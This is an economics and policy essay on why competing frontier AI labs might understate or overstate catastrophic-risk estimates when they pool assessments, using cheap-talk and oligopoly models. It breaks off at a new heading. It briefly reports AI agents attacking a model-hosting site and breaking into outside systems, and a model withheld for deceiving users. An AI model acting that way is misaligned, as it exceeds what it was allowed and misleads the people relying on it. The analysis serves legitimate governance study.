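# Incentives to misreport risk when competing AI developers pool their assessments

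## Why developers would pool risk estimates, and what they share today

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Their leaders warn publicly that such models could cause a catastrophe, and each lab judges that risk for itself before it releases a new model. A pooled assessment would replace these separate judgements with a joint one based on what several labs report. Labs could then use it to make go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model.

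Pooling is difficult because the labs compete. A high estimate can delay a lab's own product or a rival's, so a lab may want to shade its estimate, which means reporting a risk as higher or lower than it believes. Suppose lab A wants to release a finished model, and labs B and C have a say in whether it can. B and C can't be sure that A believes its own low estimate, and A can't be sure that B believes a high one.

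Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm too large for a society to absorb easily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the example of a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, earlier in 2026. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

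The boundary of frontier AI is less settled, which makes it harder to say who belongs in a pool. The Australian government plans a law for frontier companies and describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", but it has not yet set a threshold, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

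A risk estimate is a number, such as A's belief that its release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The evidence behind it includes test transcripts, incident records and the results of attempts to break the model's safeguards. B and C can check this evidence, so A can withhold it but cannot freely invent it. B and C cannot check the 2% figure, because the release would probably not cause a catastrophe whether the risk was 2% or 10%.

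A's 2% estimate also includes a forecast of A's own conduct. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI does not carry a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models. If he is right, the estimate depends partly on promises about what A will do after the release, and test results don't include those promises.

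### The unilateralist's curse

Developers have reason to pool risk estimates even if none of them is reckless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When each member of a group can take an action alone, and each acts on its own honest estimate of whether the action is good, the action happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic member effectively decides.

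Suppose five labs could each release a certain kind of model that is too dangerous to release, and each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 41%. With ten labs, that chance rises to about 65%.

This risk depends on how independent the labs' errors are. If all five labs relied on the same flawed test, they would err together, and the chance of a wrong release would drop back to 10%. Real labs' errors are probably partly correlated, since they use many of the same methods. Shared blind spots weaken the curse, but they also reduce how much pooling can correct.

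If the five labs vote instead, and a release goes ahead only when at least three judge the model safe, the chance of a wrong release falls from 41% to 0.9%, assuming their errors are independent. Requiring all five to agree would push that chance almost to zero, but if each lab also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, it would block 41% of safe releases. The curse is then reversed, because the most pessimistic lab decides.

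OpenAI takes a position close to this argument in its policy paper *a blueprint for a federal framework*, which says that no single lab, company or special interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation. But OpenAI proposes a democratic process rather than a vote among labs.

Voting uses only a sliver of what the labs know. The chance of catastrophe is what economists call a common value: it matters to everyone, and each party holds part of the information about it. Suppose A, B and C all start from a 1% chance that models of A's type are dangerous. Each lab then finds a different warning sign, and each sign turns up four times as often in dangerous models as in safe ones. One sign alone raises the estimate to 3.9%. The average of the three labs' estimates is also 3.9%, which might not alarm anyone. But if the signs are independent, the three together multiply the odds by 4 × 4 ×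 4, from 1 to 99 up to 64 to 99, and that is a probability of 39%. (Labs that knew one another's starting points could work backwards from the three estimates to the same answer. Plain averaging loses it.)

This assumes that the developers report honestly. If A hides its warning sign and reports its initial estimate of 1%, the other two signs raise the joint estimate to only 14%.

Voting is no less vulnerable to misreporting. Suppose labs A, B and C each misjudge 10% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, their errors are independent, and two "safe" votes are enough to release a model. If all three vote honestly, a dangerous model is released 2.8% of the time. If A always votes "safe", a mistake by either B or C is enough, and the rate rises to 19%. That is nearly twice the 10% rate if A decided alone and followed its honest judgement. But a lab determined to release would release every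 dangerous model if it decided alone, so even this pool restrains it somewhat.

B and C could ignore A's vote and allow the release only when both of them agree. The figure then falls to 1%, but the pool loses the judgement of the lab that knows the model best. B can also misreport. If it always votes "dangerous" to hold up a competitor, the pool wrongly blocks 19% of A's safe models, compared with 2.8% when everyone is honest.

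Rules about what a report must contain might not fix this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi supports mandatory risk reports with independent audits, but does not know how anyone would specify a report that is hard for a lab to game. He has xAI and Meta in mind, and worries that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could also game the reports if they decided to.

### What the labs share in December 2026

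Labs cooperate on safety through one working forum, a set of talks, a planned standards body and an international declaration. Through these they share, or promise to share, news of flaws and incidents, test methods and results, and proposals for common rules. As far as the public record shows, they don't pool their estimates of the overall probability of catastrophe through any of them.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded to work on frontier safety. In March 2025 it announced that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This information concerns particular dangers, such as a new way around a safeguard, and goes to fellow members, not to the public. The Forum has announced no outside check on what members share or withhold. Members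 may compare probability estimates in private, but the announced categories do not require it.

Competition law is one reason developers' sharing is so narrow. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes labs' fear that working with rivals will attract antitrust scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic's request for regulators to issue guidance on what is allowed. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn price fixing and the division of markets outright, and weigh most other agreements by their benefits and harms to competition. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, collaboration that requires access to unreleased models and proprietary safety research may face greater uncertainty, and an agreement among labs to pause development is a hard case. A joint go/no-go decision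 on A's model would come close to such a pause, since B and C would be agreeing with a competitor on when its product reaches the market.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

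The three companies initially made different proposals. In July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Hassabis's proposal would start with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of market access.

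They differed on the law as well. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety without antitrust trouble, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the three companies did not need one, as Business Today reported. Amodei writes in his essay that some forms of coordination that would slow the pace of development are "legally challenging" and will require government support. The two positions are compatible if Lehane means common test standards and Amodei means joint limits on development. A pooled release decision would count as a joint limit.

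Press accounts of the talks describe bargaining over a standards body, but mention no exchange of risk estimates and no outside party to check them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the competing Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

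So far, the talks have produced a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three labs first wanted federal oversight for it, but they went on without the government after a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, it does not appear to have opened.

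*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026; in Chinese) gives the fullest account of the Authority's intended work. The Authority would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors.

As of September, the working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself, or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that already tests some models. The labs had not set out any enforcement powers either, so it is unclear what would happen if accredited auditors found problems with a lab's account. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about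 risk by founding another organisation. Even if the plan fully succeeds, it would standardise the evidence and leave each lab to draw its own conclusion about the probability of catastrophe.

The Paris call for AI safety and security, which the French president Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, goes further in what companies promise to disclose. Its text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, stress-test results and risk assessments. For serious incidents, they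 only "recognize the value" of timely sharing, including between AI companies, and of exploring whether a mechanism for it would help.

Of these arrangements, that repository comes closest to a pool of risk assessments. But no clause calls for labs to submit probabilities or specifies how to combine them, and because the repository is limited to non-sensitive findings, a lab can leave out the results that would matter most to a rival's judgement.

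National authorities and outside evaluators are responsible for checking, and there is no common inspector. The Dutch copy of the declaration lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not. The Canadian copy lists six states and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch copy lists nine of each. BetaKit noted that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

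Other disclosures go from a single lab to an authority or an auditor rather than to rivals. Labs owe reports to US states and the EU, and six companies have promised to hire external auditors under a White House accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

These arrangements help less when some developers stay out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The Standards Authority's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download. In the five-lab example, if four labs pool their evidence so well that they never release a dangerous model but the fifth decides alone, the chance of a wrong release is still 10%.

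## What a developer gains by understating or overstating risk

Lab A's incentive to misreport its risk estimate depends on how much it gains from a release and how much of a catastrophe's damage it would bear. As an invented example, suppose that releasing its model now is worth $8 billion more to A than waiting, and that a catastrophe would cost A $100 billion and the whole world $10,000 billion. A gains from the release if the chance of catastrophe is below 8 ÷ 100, or 8%, but the world gains only if it is below 8 ÷ 10,000, or 0.08%. A company can lose no more than everything it has, so other people would bear the remaining $9,900 billion.

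Now suppose that A believes the risk is 3%, and that the pool blocks any release whose risk it estimates at above 1%. A's expected loss from a catastrophe is 3% of 100, so the release is worth 8 − 3 = 5 to A. If A reports 3%, the pool blocks the release and A gets nothing. If A reports 0.9% and the others believe it, on average A gains 5 and the world loses 292.

| Risk A believes in | Value of release to A | Value of release to the world | Pool's decision if A is honest | Report that suits A |
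|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | +7.95 | +3 | Release | Honest |
| 0.5% | +7.5 | −42 | Release | Honest |
| 3% | +5 | −292 | Block | Below 1% |
| 10% | −2 | −992 | Block | Honest |

A has no reason to lie when it believes the risk is below 1%, because the pool will approve the model anyway, or above 8%, because A itself would rather wait. Between those figures, A wants to mislead the pool. A's bias is the gap between the decision it wants and the one the pool would make with the same information. Here, their cut-offs are 7 percentage points apart. A stricter pool widens the gap. If the pool adopted the world's limit of 0.08%, it would protect the public better, but A would want to mislead it whenever A believed the risk was between 0.08% and 8%.

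How far A understates its risk depends on how the pool combines the reports. Suppose it averages them, and B and C both honestly report 1.2%. A's honest 3% would bring the average to 1.8%. Reporting 0.9% would still leave it at 1.1%, so A has to report 0.6% to bring it down to 1%. If B and C both reported more than 1.5%, even a report of zero from A would not get the model through.

The world's break-even risk is 0.08% only if the world gains exactly what A gains. Some of A's 8 may be business taken from B, which is no gain to the world, but users might also benefit in ways that A can't charge for. If users gained 72 on top of A's 8, the world's break-even risk would rise to 0.8%, still a tenth of A's.

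### What a rival gains by overstating

Suppose a delay to A's model would bring lab B an extra 2 in sales, and a catastrophe would cost B 100 as well. If B believes the risk is 0.5%, A's release would cost it 2 in lost sales and an average of 0.5 in damage, or 2.5 in total. Because of the lost sales, B would want the pool to block even a perfectly safe model. B therefore gains by reporting a risk above 1%, whatever it believes.

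B's exaggeration can help the world by accident. At a true risk of 0.5%, the world loses 42 on average from a release, so B's false alarm prevents a bad release that the pool's 1% limit would have allowed. The exaggeration does harm when the true risk is below 0.08%, but then the world loses at most 8, plus whatever users would have gained. When A understates a 3% risk, the world loses 292 on average. On these numbers understatement is far more dangerous, though the comparison would change if a delay greatly harmed the public, for example because the model would speed up medical research.

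A will also help to judge B's next release, so B might understate the risk of A's model in the hope that A returns the favour. If A did, the pool would approve models that neither lab would have passed from an unrelated developer.

A high risk estimate may also attract investors and customers, since a model that could help someone attack a power grid can probably write good software too. This gives A a reason to report a higher risk, as long as it stays under the pool's limit. A might then report 0.9% whether it believes 0.2% or 3%, and estimates in the pool would bunch just below 1%. Banks that reported their own borrowing costs for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, also had two motives, since misreporting could help them profit on trades and look creditworthy.

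### When one lab's report changes another's obligations

Some labs' safety policies contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a lab relax its safeguards when a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks as of October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to this idea explicitly or implicitly.

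Under its framework at the time, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI set more conditions for lowering its safeguards. It had to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

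To use such a clause properly, a lab has to establish that the rival's model is above the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that labs have the information to do this. Rivals keep some safeguards confidential, and their public claims may exaggerate what their models can do. A pooled assessment would supply some of the missing information, but it would come from companies that stand to gain from the result.

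If B persuades the pool that A's model is dangerous and poorly guarded, B can delay A's release and cite the same finding to cut its own safeguards. The second step is possible because the wording that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025 covered models that a rival had not yet released. A has a matching reason to overstate the risk of B's models. A also has another reason to understate the risk of its own models, because an honest estimate of 3% would save B money by letting it cut safeguards.

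The clause can also raise the real risk. If B relaxes its safeguards until its model also has a 3% risk, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.9%. Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which developers across the industry cut their safeguards to keep up with one careless competitor. In a pool, a report that overstates a careful developer's risk could start the same race.

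### Firms that can lie about their costs

In the 1980s, economists studied a similar problem: whether competing firms would share private information about costs and demand. They assumed that firms could stay silent but could not lie. *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing* (Li, 1985) found that firms that choose how much to produce and sell at the market price fully reveal information about themselves, such as their own costs, but share nothing about a factor that affects them all. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) likewise found that firms share nothing about market demand.

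Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, dropped the assumption that firms can check one another's data and proved that firms will always send misleading information if they can. According to *Communication in Cournot Oligopoly*, his model has two firms, each with a constant cost per unit that only it knows.

A firm can profit by lying about its costs. Suppose the price equals 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each firm's cost is 40 a unit. If both firms know this, each makes 20 units, the price is 60, and each earns 400. Now suppose firm 1 claims that its cost is only 10, and firm 2 believes it. Firm 2 expects firm 1 to make many more units, so it cuts its own output to 10. Firm 1, whose cost is still 40, makes 25 units. The price is then 65, and firm 1 earns 625 while firm 2 earns 250. A firm gains from appearing to have a lower cost whatever its true cost is, so firm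 2 should ignore the claim.

Firms reveal their costs in full in Li's model, where others can check their reports, but lie about them in Ziv's, where no one can. Whether others can check a report therefore matters more than whether a firm is willing to send one. Ziv also found a mechanism that makes it in a firm's own interest to tell the truth even when no one can check its report, but in some cases the mechanism costs the firms more than they gain from sharing.

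Lab B is in almost the same position as Ziv's firms, because it wants the pool to think A's model is dangerous whether or not it is. Lab A, by contrast, wants the pool to block its model if A believes the risk is above 8%. A's interests therefore partly overlap with the pool's, so its report could carry some information, while B's carries none.

The incentive to share information differs when the information is about danger rather than demand. A firm that discovers strong demand keeps quiet, because a rival who knew would produce more. But a rival who learns that frontier models are dangerous may slow down, which helps the lab that told it. A lab may therefore want its rivals to believe that frontier AI in general is very risky, and the pool to believe that the lab's own model is safe. A lab that gives alarming speeches and submits low estimates of its own model's risk could be acting consistently.

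### Does competition push estimates down or up?

Competition has led companies in other industries to hide danger. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI are under even more pressure, since both want to dominate the market before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. If a listing raised the value of A's release from 8 to 20, A's break-even risk would rise from 8% to 20%, and A would want to release a model that it believed had a one-in-six chance of causing a catastrophe.

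Labs are probably more tempted to misreport risk than the comparison with Boeing suggests. The 737 Max crashed and investigators found out why, but most likely no one would ever discover that A's 0.9% was false. But Boeing hid technical facts about its aircraft, and a pool could demand the equivalent facts from A. Some labs have published safety reports late, which also suggests that commercial pressure affects disclosure.

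Critics of the large labs suspect them of exaggerating risk. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, and said such companies want barriers to entry that protect them from challengers (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

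In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez accuses the labs of cartel behavior, saying they use fear to bend competition rules. He cites the credit-rating industry as a precedent. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose ratings counted for its capital rules, and it never published criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. They later gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities, whose collapse nearly brought down the global economy.

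Exaggeration of this kind can benefit a lab even if the resulting rules apply to it too. Suppose the labs convince a government to require an assessment costing 1 for every release. That takes an eighth of A's gain of 8, but a small developer whose release is worth 0.5 would lose money by releasing, and A may pick up its customers.

This argument has weaknesses. In August, Ferguson himself called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw bigger competitive risks in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Any barrier would hurt Gomez, so he has his own reason to describe the warnings as self-serving. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) also reports that he called the risks real and objected to a small group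 of companies being in charge of safety.

A desire to keep out newcomers also doesn't explain why a lab would hold back its own product. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its main model, after internal tests showed it was good at lying to users, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This is only one case, and OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny because its agents had broken into outside systems.

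Another explanation for the warnings doesn't depend on greed or public spirit. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modeled firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita said that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety. A lab could therefore sincerely call for rules and still understate its own model's risk while it waits for them.

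### Whether shared danger keeps labs honest

According to Fladgate's summary, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. If he is right, labs also have less reason to mislead one another, because a catastrophe caused by a false report would hurt the lab that filed it.

A's loss of 100 includes the destruction of its business, but not the possibility that a large enough catastrophe would kill its owners. If including this raises A's loss to 300, its break-even risk falls from 8% to 2.7%. At a risk of 3%, the release is then worth 8 − 9 = −1 to A, so A wants the pool to block it and reports honestly. A would still understate a risk between 1% and 2.7%. Its loss would have to reach 800 for its break-even risk to match the pool's limit of 1%.

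Competition weakens this restraint even when the owners fear for their lives. Suppose B will release a similar model whatever A does, and half of A's 3% risk would exist anyway because of B's model. A's release then adds only 1.5 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 4.5 for A, so A again wants to release. Dziuda gives the same reason why firms in her model may keep racing when the expected value of success is negative: a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, "so they may as well participate".

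In 2026, economists published several formal models of races between AI developers. The models deal with speed and don't include a stage where labs report risks, but they show how strongly a shared danger restrains rivals.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when that risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

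This partly supports Zuckerberg, because self-interest is enough when the danger is great. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and they note that restraint would be easier for firms that cared about wider losses. It should also be easier for firms whose owners feared for their lives. But the firms in the main model can see each other's capabilities. When a firm can temporarily hide its progress, restraint is harder to sustain, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The restraint therefore depends on the openness that a pool of honest reports would provide.

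Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about states. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and find that each state prefers to pause if it thinks losing control of AI would be bad enough. When the states are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, they race. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

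Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a numerical model of three labs racing through a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a lab with a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals wins it 55% of the time.

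In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much a lab prefers earlier profits), κ is how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total future value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the minimum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the same pace for every lab, no lab could gain a lead, and the minimum would be r alone, 0.25%.

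The racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If the labs still chose separately but the prize no longer rewarded speed, the chance would be 12%. In this model, shared danger therefore restrains the labs strongly unless they can gain by going faster. This restraint also weakens as more labs join, with the chance of catastrophe rising from 53% for two labs to 81% for four.

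Gan chose many of these numbers to match a scenario rather than estimating them from data. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, and set κ to match. The model therefore can't show that labs race this hard, only how much the prize must matter if they do. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8%. Removing the prize first then closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the main case.

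If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share they spend on capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Gan's payoffs imply that if a pool set and enforced one pace for three identical labs, no lab would gain a lead by misleading the others, and all three would prefer the same pace. The motive to misreport returns when the pool decides only on A's release, because A gains ground if the pool approves it and B gains ground if the pool refuses. Even labs that agreed with one another would accept more risk than the public should. In the running example, A's release brings the three labs a joint gain of 6, after subtracting the 2 that B loses. If each lab would lose 100 in a catastrophe, together they would accept a risk of up to 2%, 25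 times the world's limit.

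## How much unverifiable reports can convey

Lab A's 2% estimate is what economists call cheap talk, a report that is free to send, binds no one and cannot be checked. The pool may still learn something from it, but how much depends on how far A's interests differ from the pool's. Game theorists have worked out this relationship exactly for simple cases.

### Why a biased lab can only report categories

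The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender who knows a fact sends a message about it to a receiver, who doesn't know the fact and takes an action that affects them both. In a pool, A is the sender, the fact is the risk of A's AI model, and the other labs together are the receiver. They respond more strongly the higher they think the risk is, for example by ordering a longer delay.

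In the usual textbook case, the risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. (The scale could run from no risk to the highest risk anyone thinks plausible, rather than being a literal probability.) The pool wants its response to equal the risk, and A wants a response that is lower by a fixed amount b, its bias, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the response it wanted and the response it got.

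Suppose b is 0.05 and the pool believes whatever A reports. If the risk is 0.50, A wants a response of 0.45, so it reports 0.45. The pool can work this out, so it adds 0.05 to every report. A then reports 0.40, the pool has to add 0.10, and so on without end. A therefore can't credibly report the exact risk, even though A and the pool want almost the same response.

Coarse reports can remain honest because they don't allow small lies. Suppose A can only report "low", "medium" or "high", and the pool takes "low" to mean a risk below 0.533, "medium" a risk from there to 0.867, and "high" anything above that. The pool responds with the middle of the reported range: 0.267, 0.700 or 0.933. If the risk is 0.60, A would like a response of 0.55. Reporting "medium" gets 0.700, which is 0.15 too high, while reporting "low" gets 0.267, which is 0.283 too low. A therefore honestly reports "medium".

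The cuts have to be in exactly these places. At a risk of 0.533, A wants a response of 0.483, which is halfway between the pool's responses to "low" (0.267) and "medium" (0.700), so A is indifferent between the two reports. It prefers "low" below that risk and "medium" above it. If the cut were at 0.50, A would still report "low" at a risk of 0.51, and the pool would be wrong to take "low" to mean a risk below 0.50.

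For A to be indifferent at every cut, each category must be narrower than the one below it by 4b. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, derives this for a sender who wants a lower response than the receiver does. With b at 0.05, the three widths are 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. A fourth category would need a negative width. In general, N categories fit only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

With b at 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four. Solving for N gives the largest possible number of categories, which is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. The table gives examples, where the typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the true risk and the pool's estimate.

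| A's bias b | Most categories possible | Share of the scale in the lowest category | Pool's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 70% | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% | 0.29 |

When only one category is left, A's report conveys nothing. The lowest category is always the widest, so the pool learns least about the models that A describes as safe. Reports of high risk are more precise, because A would rather not make them.

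The pool can also fail to reach even this level of communication. If it ignores every report, A has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if A's words are meaningless the pool is right to ignore them. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under some further assumptions, both sides do best on average with as many categories as possible, and that the pool then learns more the closer their interests are. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such categories exist, and repaired it. The theorem was correct.)

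The vagueness hurts A too. The pool's response is right on average within each category, so vagueness makes the response less accurate without lowering it on average. If A could commit to exact honesty before testing its model, its average loss would be 0.0025. With three categories it is 0.0184, about seven times as much. But once A had its test results, it would want to break that commitment.

The pool might also do better by letting A choose the response. The result would then always be off by 0.05, whereas the typical error is 0.13 when the pool listens to A and decides for itself. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, credits Wouter Dessein with the general result that listening beats delegating only when the conflict of interest is large enough. In this case the conflict has to be above about 0.29, and A's reports are worthless at that level.

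### A yes-or-no decision

In the running example, A and the pool disagree only about risks between the pool's limit of 1% and A's break-even risk of 8%, whereas A's bias in the textbook case is the same at every level of risk. A's reports can therefore convey some information even though the two cut-offs are far apart.

Unverifiable reports can convey little because the pool can only approve or block the release. Developer A will send whatever message gets the release approved if it believes the risk is below 8%, and whatever message gets it blocked if it believes the risk is higher. A may report 0.2% or 0.9%, but the pool can learn at most whether A believes the risk is above or below 8%.

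Whether this helps depends on how common risks between 1% and 8% are. Imagine 100 models like A's, of which 80 carry a risk of 0.5%, ten a risk of 3% and ten a risk of 10%. The average is 1.7%, so without a report from A the pool would block them all. A asks to release the 90 with risks of 0.5% or 3%, and the pool agrees because their average risk is 0.8%. The pool then blocks the ten riskiest models and releases the 80 it would have wanted to release, along with ten it would have blocked if it had known their risk.

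If instead 50 of the models carry a risk of 0.5%, 40 a risk of 3% and 10 a risk of 10%, A again asks to release 90, but their average risk is now 1.6% and the pool blocks everything. A loses 50 releases that the pool would have approved had it known their risk, because A would make the same claims about a model with a 3% risk as about one with a 0.5% risk.

So the pool either ignores A's report or does exactly what A would have done alone.

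A fairly small change in A's incentives can matter a lot. If its owners fear for their lives and its break-even risk is 2.7% rather than 8%, A asks to release only the 50 safest models, and the pool approves them and blocks the rest, as it would with full information. A's break-even risk is still nearly three times the pool's, but none of the models has a risk between the two.

### When lying costs something

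Lying usually has drawbacks for the liar. Kartik lists three: someone may check later and punish the liar, falsifying figures takes work, and many people dislike lying. He adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model, and it grows at an increasing rate with the size of the lie. His sender wants to seem higher on the scale than it is, whereas A wants its model to seem less risky, so his results apply to A with the scale reversed.

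In the textbook case with b at 0.05, A reports a risk of 0.50 as about 0.45 if misreporting the risk by some amount hurts A as much as a response that misses A's wish by the same amount. The pool expects this and reads 0.45 as 0.50. Lying hurts A and deceives no one, but A can't stop, because if it reported 0.50 the pool would take the risk to be 0.55.

This is much better for the pool than three categories, because the pool can work out the exact risk from almost any report. The exception is the bottom of the scale. Each lab has to understate its risk to look safer than labs with slightly higher risk, and eventually there are no lower numbers left to report. In this example, A reports zero whenever the risk is below about 0.07. Kartik proves that some bunching of this kind remains however strong the disincentive to lie, as long as the scale has an end. This is a problem for a pool that judges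 releases, because a lab that wants approval will report numbers close to zero.

If A has a tenth as much to lose from lying, it reports a risk of 0.50 as about 0.08 and any risk below about 0.45 as zero. The pool can still infer 0.50 from a report of 0.08. But because the pool expects labs to understate risk, a lab that honestly reported 0.08 would look as dangerous as one that believed 0.50.

To decode A's report, the pool also needs to know A's bias and how reluctant A is to lie. It might be able to estimate the bias from the expected revenue of a release, but the reluctance depends on things like the consciences of A's staff and their fear of leaks. If the pool guessed that the reluctance was weak when it was strong, it would read a report of 0.08 as 0.50 when the true risk was about 0.13.

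People in experiments often reveal more than cheap talk theory predicts, which suggests that they are reluctant to lie even when no one can punish them for it. Kartik's model fits this finding.

### Several labs reporting at once

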